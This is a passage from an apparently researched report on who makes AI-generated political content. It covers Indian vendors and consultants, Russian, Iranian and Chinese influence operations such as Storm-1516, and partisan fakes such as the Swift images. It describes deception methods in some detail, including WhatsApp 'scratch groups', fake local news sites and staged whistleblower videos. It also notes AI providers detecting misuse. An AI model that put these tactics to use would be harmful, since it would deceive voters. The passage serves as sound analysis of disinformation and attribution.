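The most systematic evidence on why vendors made the content they did comes from Daepp and colleagues, who conducted 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, totaling 64 hours. The 35 participants in Taiwan were what the study calls defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. The team interviewed them between 20 December 2023 and 19 January 2024, around the election of 13 January. The 37 participants in India included defenders but also creators such as political consultants, influencers, advertisers and the founders of AI firms. Those interviews took place in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai between 3 and 21 June 2024, just after the voting. In both places the team started with people whom experts recommended, then followed up their contacts until new interviews added little. The lead researcher coded every transcript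 herself, using themes she had drawn from a fifth of the interviews.

The Indian creators said they mostly wanted to persuade people and could do so without fooling anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made a flattering picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI. He said people who accepted the story behind the picture did not care whether it was real, so the message still got through. Making the use of AI obvious also reduced the risk of a defamation case. Several founders of AI firms said they had turned down "unethical" requests because they feared legal trouble.

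The study is weaker evidence on how common honest vendors were. It reports what people in one network said, and a consultant who forged recordings would have had good reason to decline an interview. The team let participants remain anonymous, which helps, but it also let them review their quotations before publication. It paid the Indian participants between $100 and $400 each, at consultants' rates, and did not pay those in Taiwan. Most importantly, the people describing their own ethics made their living selling AI content to politicians. Daepp and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may lean too heavily on India, because they interviewed no creators in Taiwan.

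Some of their own interviews also complicate the claim about persuasion. One influencer explained that ChatGPT wrote more varied captions for a hashtag trend than a hired writer could, and that without this variety fact-checkers would notice the pattern and call the posts sponsored. Those captions, an example of AIPasta, need not contain false statements about a politician, but their purpose was to hide a paid campaign. "Persuading rather than deceiving" therefore describes the portrayals of candidates better than it describes the trade as a whole.

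### The requests that Jadoun refused

Jadoun has described turning down the same kinds of request in many interviews. Clients wanted a rival's face on a compromising video or a rival's voice saying something damaging. Some campaigns asked for poor-quality fakes of their own candidate, which they could use to cast doubt on any real video that leaked, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal (2024). Jadoun told Open Magazine about a politician who expected a rival to release a sex video of him and wanted a copy with somebody else's face, so that he could call the original a fake.

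Reports differ on how many unethical requests Jadoun received and refused. He told Sky News that 45 to 50% of requests were unethical, and the Sun Journal report put it at more than half. WIRED counted more than 250 messages asking for unauthorised deepfakes, while New Lines Magazine reported that he had refused 50 to 70 requests since the previous year. These figures could all be true if many of the 250 messages never became serious enquiries. But they are one man's estimates, and each refusal also helps his reputation with respectable clients.

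His limits on political work also changed. In late 2023 he told Open Magazine that his political deepfakes addressed party workers, not voters. In January 2024 The Christian Science Monitor's *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?* described him as reluctant to take political work at all, because India had no guidelines on deepfakes. By April he was building a clone of Rathore to reach 300,000 voters. He later told Rebelo (2024), a journalist at the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, that he had stopped taking political projects after the second of the seven rounds of voting because of what parties were asking for. A vendor's description of his own rules can therefore go out of date within months, though none of this shows that he made a malicious fake.

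Shortly before the Rathore recording, Jadoun, Nayagam and a third AI firm signed an "Ethical AI Coalition" manifesto, promising to protect personal data and the integrity of elections and not to create or distribute harmful content. Jadoun also told Daepp and colleagues that he had decided to put a visible watermark on his work. Shukla doubts that such labels achieve much, since few Indians yet know what they mean and people readily pass on emotional content from someone they trust. Most of the reported volume was phone calls, where a visible mark doesn't work and the caller would have to say that the voice was artificial. Jadoun told Sky News that the conversational agent he was developing would introduce itself as an AI-generated avatar, but many people who received iToConnect's calls in 2023 didn't realize the voice was artificial. Voters came to party offices delighted that the candidate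 had rung them personally, and puzzled party workers phoned the company to ask what was going on.

Authorised content can still deceive the people who receive it. The candidate had agreed to the voice cloning and the words, so the calls were not deepfakes in the narrow sense, but voters believed they had had a personal conversation with the candidate. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness told WIRED that delighting voters "doesn't excuse the deception".

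### Vendors who made deceptive fakes

The best evidence that vendors also made hostile fakes comes from the state elections of November 2023, a few months before the general election. Outlook Business' *Deepfake Elections* drew on interviews with almost a dozen people from political consultancies that together served all the major parties. A consultant working on the Telangana election said he had "deployed" a deepfake against an opponent the week before, and that nobody would expose the practice because "everyone's hands are dirty". Another, who had worked on four state elections, described images that showed female opponents drinking alcohol and portrayed male opponents as womanisers or as disrespectful of their own religion and caste.

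The consultants spread this material through WhatsApp, where users could not report misleading posts as they could on Facebook or X. They built "scratch groups", sorted them by how gullible they thought the members were, and preferred members aged 18 to 25. They also bought existing groups from local influencers. Control of a 250-member group in a rural constituency cost about 5,000 rupees ($60), or 20 rupees a member. That was 40 times the price of an AI call, but the buyer could reuse the group.

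These admissions could harm the consultants who made them, so they deserve more weight than a vendor's account of his own good conduct. However, they are anonymous, and Outlook Business did not match any clip to the consultant who made it. "Deployed" may also mean that the consultant distributed a fake someone else produced. The interviews are good evidence that some consultancies took part in such work, but poor evidence of how much they did.

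Other counts suggest that the flood the article described did not arrive in 2024. Only 12 of the 258 fact-checks BOOM published between March and the end of May concerned AI-made images and videos, one of its journalists told New Lines Magazine. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur built a detection tool, told Rebelo that he had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months but received 800 to 1,000. Neither count would include fakes that stayed inside scratch groups.

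Malicious clients may also not have needed a specialist. Jadoun told Rebelo that parties did not go to companies for unethical fakes, because they could make them on their own or through "other people who have bad intentions". He said anyone could clone ten voices for less than five dollars. Jadoun has an interest in distancing himself from unethical work, but his account is plausible. In the days before Delhi voted, a Facebook page called West Delhi Welfare Society paid about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees apiece to promote two videos in which cloned newsreaders reported invented poll leads for an opposition candidate. The payments show that the page distributed the videos, but not whether a vendor, a party or an enthusiast made them.

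### Who answers for a vendor's fake

The vendor is responsible for making the content and the client for ordering it. A client who approves a script is responsible for its message even without using the software. A vendor who knows that a recording will pass as genuine is not excused by having been hired to make it. If the client asked only for "something on the opposition" and the studio chose forgery, the studio bears most of the blame, though the client could still have refused to use the result.

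In May 2024 India's Election Commission told parties to remove any deepfake within three hours of receiving notice, whoever had made it, though Shukla notes that it did not make clear what counted as notice. No Indian law dealt specifically with AI endorsements. Mirza Faizan Asad, a lawyer, told South First (*Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma*, 2025) that misleading or defamatory ones might still be crimes under general laws, and called the matter "a very grey area".

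A vendor can have its client's approval without having consent from everyone concerned. IndiaSpeaks had permission from Jayalalithaa's party to use her voice, but not from her family. In another state, hundreds of thousands of calls used a clone of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's voice, built from speeches available online, to endorse a local candidate. WIRED does not mention any permission from Modi.

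The Karunanidhi video is harder to attribute because its use changed. Muonium made it, and Nayagam told Shukla that people in the film industry had ordered it for a book launch that was meant to be private, but that it "quickly became viral and political". By his account, no party ordered the original video. The campaigners who later used the dead man's image to promote candidates were responsible for that use. Muonium then worked directly for the PMK, a Tamil Nadu party, making AI films about the history of the Vanniyar community.

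An influencer can fall into several of these categories. One who is paid to post a finished clip is a paid amplifier, one who is paid to make the clip is a vendor, and one who makes the same clip for free because he admires the candidate is a supporter. The post looks identical in all three cases. Daepp and colleagues describe a large grey market in which campaigns hired influencers, bought posts from content farms (operations that build online audiences to sell access to them) and messaged voters directly. One buyer hired an operation to comment on her behalf, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed.

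Vendors also work for both sides. A few hours after filming Rathore for the BJP, Jadoun met Manoj Bhagat, a young politician from the rival Congress party, who wanted his own voice and image kept on file for future greetings. A consultant whom South First calls Shantanu said that parties on both sides had commissioned his team in 2024. So investigators who trace a hostile clip to a studio learn little about which party ordered it. The same caution applied to Steve Kramer's work for the Phillips campaign.

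Vendors who hold clients' data can also be suspected of making fakes they didn't make. When a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal in November 2023, many of Jadoun's followers assumed he had made it, because he had once worked with her and had her facial data. Plain-clothes police officers visited him, but they wanted help judging whether a recording of a politician was real.

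### The trade since 2024

Demand for vendors grew after the general election, at least in Tamil Nadu. Shantanu expected more orders for the 2026 state election than he had received in 2024. Before the 2026 vote, Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* reported that the state's parties increasingly depended on firms that provide generative AI. Neither source gives revenue or volume, so the size of the growth is unclear.

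Some parties brought the work in-house. During the state election campaign in Bihar, a member of one party's digital team told BOOM (2025) that consultants had given the team some early training and that it now did most of the work itself. He said people hired from the market usually left after a short time, while his colleagues had been there for years. He said the team's memes and animated ads reached nearly 70 million people a month. If other parties also move the work in-house, AI content will keep increasing while vendors make a smaller share of it.

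Clients can still conceal their role by hiring outside firms. When South First asked the DMK, Stalin's party, about its reported contracts with consultancies for 2026, a spokesman neither confirmed nor denied them (South First's *Tamil Nadu 2026*). exchange4media's *State polls* (2026) found that agencies that do not disclose their clients placed 17 crore rupees (170 million) of political advertising, with or without AI, a fifth of the total it examined. India has required labels on AI-generated content since February 2026, but a label tells viewers only that a clip is artificial, not who paid for it. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) also traced at least 19 unlabelled AI visuals between January and April.

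Material that looks like the work of ordinary partisans may also come from hired vendors and consultants. The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation*, published on 2 December 2026, opens with an AI video of the opposition politician Akhilesh Yadav as a pole dancer. It traces such "third-party" political content to consultancies, smaller firms and middlemen, including firms that work for the BJP and for Congress. Anyone classifying such a clip by its appearance would probably have attributed it to a supporter.

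Indian consultants have reportedly done covert work abroad as well. *From Kenya To The US Midterms* (Singh, 2026) describes an investigation into their role in undisclosed online campaigns in Kenya and the United States. Such campaigns make attribution harder whether or not they use AI. If a consultancy in Delhi posts on behalf of an American client, a platform that traces the accounts to India will find a foreign operation, even though the client may live in the United States.

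## Content made by foreign governments and their contractors

Here, a foreign operation is an attempt to influence one country's politics that another government, or someone acting for it, secretly orders or pays for. The person who runs the AI tool may be an intelligence officer, a freelancer or a citizen of the target country. A consultancy in Delhi that posts about American politics for a private American client does not count, because the definition depends on the client.

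Companies that report on such campaigns often define them differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation by its deception about who is behind it and does not require a foreign government to be involved, so OpenAI's reports can include domestic cases. For example, in July 2024 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda involved in posting election comments on X, according to SAN's *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* (2024).

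### From a state agency to a voter's screen

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the mayor in the earlier examples to lose. One of its officers gives a research institute money and a theme, corruption at the hospital. The institute pays an expatriate who runs websites, and he has a language model write thousands of ordinary news articles so that his sites pass for local papers. Then, in a video on a new channel, an actor playing a nurse describes a bribe. One of the fake papers reports her story, friendly influencers share the report, and a voter sees it in a neighbour's post. The officer is the commissioner, the institute is a go-between, and the expatriate is both vendor and maker.

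Investigators usually start with a social media post and work backwards. Hosting records may connect a fake newspaper to an expatriate, and payments may connect him to an institute. Connecting the institute to a foreign government officer normally takes an intelligence service, so outsiders have the most trouble checking the link that makes the operation foreign.

### Storm-1516 and John Mark Dougan

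Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian network that has spread invented stories in the West since 2023. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) describes its usual method. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist makes an accusation on a new video channel. Seemingly unrelated websites, some posing as American newspapers, then report the accusation. Days or weeks later, Americans repeat the story, probably without knowing where it came from.

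Researchers at Clemson University traced the internet address of one of these papers, DC Weekly, to other sites connected with John Mark Dougan. Dougan is a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow and later became a Russian citizen. In *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online disinformation, counted 167 sites that appeared to belong to his network.

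A Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, drew on more than 150 documents from a European intelligence service, mostly dated March 2021 to August 2024. They show that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, began sending payments to Dougan's Moscow bank account in April 2022. They also show that Dougan received support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow institute founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin and headed by Valery Korovin.

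The documents also describe how Dougan used AI. By mid-2023 he was telling Korovin that he filled DC Weekly with Russian news articles that AI had translated into English and made more critical of NATO and the American government. In the spring of 2024 his sites began to have trouble using Western AI systems. He asked Korovin for money to build a server that would generate its own content. The server began running that summer.

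The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, from December 2024, makes similar claims on the government's behalf. It says that CGE, on the GRU's orders, used generative AI to quickly produce disinformation for at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets and appeared to confirm one another's stories. CGE built its own server for the AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked the work. GRU money helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and the websites.

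The Treasury statement does not mention Dougan. It refers to "U.S.-based facilitators", which does not obviously include him, since he lives in Moscow. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, which calls the network CopyCop, says that the Post and the Treasury together established links between Dougan, CGE and the GRU, but the information about Dougan comes from the Post. The two accounts may also rely on the same intelligence, in which case the Treasury statement adds official support but little new evidence.

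Dougan told the Post that nobody paid him, that he did not run the sites and that the documents must be fabricated. Korovin and Dugin also rejected the claims. But Recorded Future reports that Dougan complained at a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that there were no very good AI models for amplifying Russian news. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to retrain a Western model. During a later interview with French television, his screen showed software for running language models on a personal computer. Dougan thus came close to admitting that he generates pro-Russian content, though this evidence doesn't show who pays him.

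The GRU's and CGE's roles are officially attributed, while Dougan's is inferred from strong evidence. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries implicated in the Storm-1516 manoeuvres* (2025) attributed Storm-1516 to Russian actors and counted 77 campaigns since 2023. American intelligence officials said that Russia had created one of the most widely seen videos of the 2024 campaign, and NewsGuard connected that video to Dougan.

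Storm-1516 mainly targeted Ukraine, but it also intervened in the French, American and German elections. Most of the 77 campaigns were not mainly about elections. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* says that the French agency VIGINUM, which investigates foreign digital interference, found at least 20 that aimed to help or hurt candidates or parties.

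### What AI added to the Russian sites

AI mainly helped the network produce more text. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (2025), a separate study from the work by Daepp and colleagues with the same main title, compared the output of one propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. After the change, the site produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

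This is better evidence than a security company's impression because it measures a real operation over time. But it covers only one site, whose budget or staff may have changed in the same period. The respondents also read the articles because researchers asked them to, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have found the articles on their own.

Much of the network's extra text probably had few readers. Recorded Future found 35 new sites aimed at Americans in 2025. Only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing news, almost certainly rewritten by a language model. This made the fake papers look real until the operators needed one to carry an invented story. The rewriting was careless, and one article from February 2025 still included a line of model output giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023.

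NewsGuard's audience figures also suggest a smaller effect than the Post's article implies. Its researcher McKenzie Sadeghi said that the network's reach had grown dramatically after the new server started, from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million by October. The second figure counts views since September 2023, so both are probably running totals. If so, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month in the eight months up to May and 5.3 million a month in the next five, a rise of about 12%. Interest in political stories would have risen anyway in the last months of an American presidential campaign.

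### AI fakes and staged videos

Storm-1516 also used people on camera. Its first big success, in October 2023, was a story that the wife of Ukraine's president had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. The supposed former Cartier employee in the story's video was a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg. VIGINUM says the network spread deepfakes as well as videos that sometimes used amateur actors.

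Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) describes two Storm-1516 videos about Kamala Harris from late August and early September. In one, an on-screen actor supported the false claim that Harris had left a girl paralysed in a 2011 hit-and-run. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian troll farm behind fake story about supposed Harris hit and run* reported that Microsoft said the actor was paid, but Microsoft's report does not mention payment. The table lists these videos with other Russian fakes from the campaign.

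| Content | How it was made | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed Harris supporters attacking a supposed Trump rally-goer | Apparently staged; Microsoft mentions no AI | Millions of views |
| Harris and the hit-and-run | Actor on screen, plus a days-old site posing as a San Francisco news outlet | No count from Microsoft |
| Accusation that Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, had abused a student | Unclear: an AI-made accuser or a manipulated video | Nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours |
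| Barack Obama implying that Democrats had ordered the July attempt on Trump's life | Deepfake audio | Among the network's most viral items, according to the Post |
| A New York billboard with false claims about Harris, from another Russian group, Storm-1679 | Fake billboard; tool not stated | Over 100,000 views on X in four hours |

The Walz video shows how hard it can be to tell AI content from other fakes. NewsGuard thought the accuser was probably an AI-generated persona. The Treasury says CGE "manipulated" a video to accuse a vice-presidential candidate, presumably Walz, but lists this separately from CGE's use of generative AI. Russia's responsibility is therefore better established than the use of AI in the video. If someone altered it by conventional means, the most widely seen item in the table with an exact count was a fake made without AI.

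Fortune (2024) reported that Russian efforts had gained little traction before the videos of late summer. This suggests that an outrageous accusation and a convincing performance mattered more than the technology. Microsoft had similarly reported in April that state-backed AI content rarely reached many people. Fake news stories with a copied media logo had gained several times more views than any fully synthetic video it had assessed. Its analysts thought that adding a little AI audio to real footage worked better than making a wholly artificial video. They cited the Slovak recording as an example of convincing audio but did not attribute it to any state.

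By October, AI played a more visible part in these operations. Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence efforts* (2024) described AI-enhanced videos from Russian actors, including one in which Harris appeared to insult Trump. The Russian network Storm-1516 has since used AI much more. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-made videos from the network in the first three months of 2026. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia alone.

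The reach figures do not show how many people the operations reached. One person can account for several views, automated accounts can add more, and a view may mean only that a post appeared on a screen. Five million views of the Walz video could therefore represent far fewer than five million people, some of them outside the United States. The figures also do not show how many viewers believed the story.

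### China before Taiwan's election

Actors affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party also used AI in connection with Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024, according to Microsoft. The company mentions this in one sentence of its April report on the American election and does not describe the material or its reach. The attribution is Microsoft's own, so it counts as inferred.

The most prolific Chinese user of AI in Microsoft's reports is Storm-1376, better known as Spamouflage, which posts AI images, memes and videos on many subjects. In April 2024 Microsoft thought that China was using AI more effectively than Russia to create and improve such material. However, Microsoft also found that state-backed AI content, including China's, rarely spread widely.

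By September 2024 Microsoft had reported that another Chinese-linked group, Storm-1852, was much more nimble and effective with American audiences than Spamouflage. Storm-1852's accounts mostly posed as conservative voters, replied to comments and polled their followers. Within four to five hours of the first attempt to assassinate Trump, they released short videos edited from news footage. Microsoft did not mention AI in its description of this work.

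The people Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain opinions look more common than they were, and AIPasta suits that purpose well. The lead author works at Microsoft Research, so the study is not fully independent of Microsoft, which made the attribution, but its evidence comes from Taiwanese fact-checkers, journalists and officials.

A later case shows how AI text can create a false impression of public opinion. Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). They then used it to write a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

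### Iran's articles and comments

The evidence that Iran used AI in its 2024 election content comes from company findings. SAN reports that an Iranian operation in August used OpenAI's models to write long articles and comments about the American election. That same month, Microsoft described Iranian websites that posed as American news outlets and used generative AI. OpenAI said in October that none of the election operations it had found, including the Iranian one, had gone viral.

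The American government's evidence on Iran is mostly about activities other than the use of AI. In the same December statement, the Treasury sanctioned the Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for planning influence operations before the election, but did not say that the center had used AI. It also described thefts of private information from people connected with the presidential campaigns. So the government has officially attributed interference in 2024 to Iran, but the companies whose tools or customers were involved have inferred Iran's use of AI.

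A ban did not necessarily end such an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists the Iranian network Storm-2035 under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity", meaning it had returned after earlier action against it.

### When the maker is foreign and the client is unknown

STOIC, an Israeli firm, is hard to place in any of these groups. In May 2024 OpenAI said the firm's operation had used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent people to post them. Some of the activity targeted India's election, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Meta banned the firm from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

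OpenAI could see which accounts had made the text, so its evidence about the maker is good. Who paid for the Indian material, if anyone did, has not been publicly established. It was domestic campaigning by a foreign vendor if an Indian party or businessman ordered it, and a foreign operation if a foreign government did. The firm may also have made it without a client, as a sample for future customers. Under the definition used here, the Indian material belongs with vendors whose client is unknown, but a database that sorts by the maker's nationality would count it as foreign.

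Investigators can also mistake foreign-funded content for domestic content. The US Justice Department accused the Russian state broadcaster RT of channelling hundreds of thousands of dollars to American influencers who repeated Kremlin talking points. Because the influencers and their accounts were American, an investigator without the payment records would have classed their posts as the work of domestic supporters.

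Hired work of this kind may become more common. C. Shawn Eib, who heads investigations at the detection firm Alethea, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering costs enough for many more firms to sell such services. If he is right, investigators will more often identify a commercial supplier and then have to find out whether its client was a government.

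### What the tool companies can see

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from companies reporting on their own systems. OpenAI sees what people type into ChatGPT, Meta sees accounts on Facebook, and Microsoft reports on groups its analysts already track. An operation that avoids all three, for example by using a private server as Dougan did, may leave no trace in their reports.

Even when a company catches an operation, it may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned of a much wider effort from the same person's status reports, which ChatGPT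 had helped to edit.

The companies also have commercial interests. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and Recorded Future's report recommends its own products to readers. An AI company looks responsible when it reports that it caught an operation early and that hardly anyone saw the posts. The finding that "none of them went viral" covers only the operations OpenAI detected, which are less likely to include those run by careful operators.

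This bias probably affects attribution more than the estimate of the number of widely seen fakes. A video with five million views attracts fact-checkers whoever made it, so a successful operation is unlikely to escape notice entirely. Fact-checkers can still miss foreign involvement, so the IPIE's 20% foreign share could be too low.

### OpenAI's findings of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian group, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and also interfered in Argentine and Bolivian politics. It appears to have controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. The center's Latin American staff seem to have done real research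 without knowing who employed them.

According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI thought that the Russians ran the center because they had used ChatGPT to write reports about wages, hiring and dismissals there, which an outside observer would have had little reason to do. Internal reports are unusually good evidence of who did what, but they are weaker evidence of results because contractors have reason to exaggerate to their superiors. OpenAI could check some of the claims against fact-checks and official denials.

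Two fake recordings show what AI contributed. One had the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In the other, which spread during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) says the operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. It is impossible to tell from a script whether a cloned voice or a human speaker then read it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a blog post on the report, OpenAI mostly did not see the operators making campaign content with its models.

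OpenAI did not name a Russian agency, but it pointed to Politology, which reportedly succeeded the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. The operators had asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. That is a reasonable lead but weak proof, because a competitor or customer might have asked about it just as often.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly on the conflict between the United States and Iran, with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The group's own social media comments drew few likes or replies. OpenAI said the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire, so the client is uncertain, as it is with STOIC.

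OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It had seldom rated an earlier operation above 2. Both groups succeeded largely by old methods. The Russians had real employees, and the Iranians had real editors publish their work. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had said in 2024 that AI helped with volume and translation but not with getting content in front of people credibly.

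The report also identified foreign makers behind stories already in circulation. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the report linked Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. Officials and fact-checkers had already denied some of the stories without knowing where they came from. A database compiled that summer would probably have listed the maker of the fake water company recording as unknown.

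## Content made by supporters, satirists and fraudsters

The makers in this class produced AI political content on their own initiative, without a request or payment from a party, campaign, government or other client. Supporters wanted to help a side, satirists wanted to amuse people, and fraudsters and content farms wanted money. These motives often mix, since someone who mocks one party's candidates for a living may have all three. It is hard to prove that a maker had no client, so it can be unclear who belongs in this class.

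### Who made the Swift images

Donald Trump's post of 18 August 2024, captioned "I accept!", combined pictures that came from opposite sides of the election. A Democrat made the original picture of Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam. In NBC Boston's *The AI-generated Taylor Swift endorsement Trump shared* (2024), the artist, who asked to stay anonymous, says he made it in December 2023. He gave an AI image generator the prompt "Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam", then used Photoshop to add text saying that Taylor wanted people to vote for Joe Biden. He posted it in a pro-Biden Facebook group with 8,000 members. NBC saw that post, and a reverse-image search found no earlier copy.

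Eight months later, on 17 August, a pro-Trump account on X with over 340,000 followers posted a version with Trump's name in place of Biden's. The account did not answer when NBC asked whether it had made the change. The artist has admitted his role, and the evidence supports this well, but the editor who reversed his message is unknown. That editor probably didn't need AI, because replacing a name is ordinary image editing. The picture came from both AI and other software, though Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell which had been used in their analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

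DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) traced the pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts to an X account called @amuse, which posted them on 17 August with a "satire" label. The post claimed that Swift's fans wanted a strong leader after a suspected terror plot had forced her to cancel concerts in Vienna. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump shares AI-generated images of Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him* (2024) reported that the account acknowledged the pictures were AI-made, and counted at least 15 AI-generated women in Trump's post.

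The Guardian's *How did Donald Trump end up posting Taylor Swift deepfakes?* (2024) concluded that Alexander Muse, a Texas-based writer and entrepreneur, appears to run the "amuse" account. The account is linked to a Substack newsletter with the same articles that Muse publishes on LinkedIn, where his username is also "amuse". This is a good inference, though not an admission. The Guardian also attributes the pictures to the John Milton Freedom Foundation, a small Texas non-profit that lists Muse as a consultant, because the post carried a watermark naming the foundation as its sponsor. A sponsor's watermark is weak evidence of who generated the pictures, and the account put the same watermark on its other headlines.

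Trump brought the pictures to a much larger audience and changed their meaning by mixing them with the unlabelled Uncle Sam picture and real photographs. The account holder told CBS News that Trump had got "the joke" (*Trump shares fake "Swifties for Trump" images*). Trump's followers had less reason to see it as a joke, since he was accepting the endorsement. The Hill's *Trump on AI-generated Taylor Swift images* (2024) reports that he later said "somebody else generated them". The evidence supports this, but he was responsible for combining the pictures.

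The post also backfired. On 10 September Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and gave the fake endorsement as one reason for making her choice public.

### Invented voters and invented quotations

Other American supporters made pictures of voters who did not exist. The BBC's *Trump supporters target black voters with faked AI images*, published in the spring of 2024, found dozens of fakes showing Black people as Trump supporters. Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida, admitted that he and his team had made one, showing Trump with his arms around a group of Black women at a party. Kaye attached it to an article about Black support for Trump and shared it with his more than one million Facebook followers, several of whom appeared to believe it. He told the BBC, "I'm not claiming it is accurate," and said that anyone who changed their vote because of one picture had only themselves to blame.

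A picture of Trump with Black men on a front porch came from a satirical account and drew little attention there. It spread after someone reposted it with a false caption saying Trump had stopped his motorcade to meet them. The BBC traced a post with over 1.3 million views to a Trump supporter in Michigan who used the name Shaggy. He blocked the reporter when she asked about the picture. An Atlanta taxi driver believed the picture when she showed it to him and said it strengthened his view that Trump supported Black people.

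The BBC found no evidence directly linking these images to Trump's campaign. Kaye's role is well established because he publicly admitted it. The finding is weaker for the other images because reporters could not examine the campaign's payments or messages.

In Britain, the BBC identified a group of X accounts that shared clips of politicians saying things they had not said before the July 2024 general election. The BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* describes a television clip in which Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, seems to mutter "silly woman" about his colleague Diane Abbott. An account called Men for Wes posted it. In the replies, a user called Murray posed as a floor manager on the programme and vouched for the clip. Another user claimed that the BBC had removed the episode from its streaming service, which might have discouraged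 people from checking. When the group circulated a fake of the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst calling voters "thick", Murray posed as a sound engineer.

Some of the accounts seemed to coordinate on Discord, a chat service, where they called themselves a "Shitposting Army". Shitposting means posting large amounts of ironic, low-effort material to provoke people and derail discussion. Several accounts often posted in support of Palestinians and of Jeremy Corbyn, Labour's former left-wing leader. At least two of the people behind them seemed to live in Britain and to be in their twenties or thirties. The person running Men for Wes refused to give a name but said the aim was to "muddy the water", as a corrective to politicians who misrepresent themselves. Another member joked that the Labour Party had given them a handbook and a list of tasks, which someone could have mistaken for evidence that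 the party had commissioned the content.

UK Election Analysis' *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'* criticises the BBC for putting deepfakes in one category with crude fakes and "mash-ups", which remix real clips for comic effect. The criticism is fair for one of the group's videos, in which Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, makes an obscene remark about a milkshake that someone had thrown over him. It is also unclear which tools the group used, since the BBC calls the clips both "doctored" and "deepfake" without explaining how it established that AI was involved. But someone also posed as a member of the production crew and swore that the footage was real, which does not normally happen with a comic mash-up. The BBC later reported that X had removed several of the accounts after the investigation.

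### The Harris parody and its missing label

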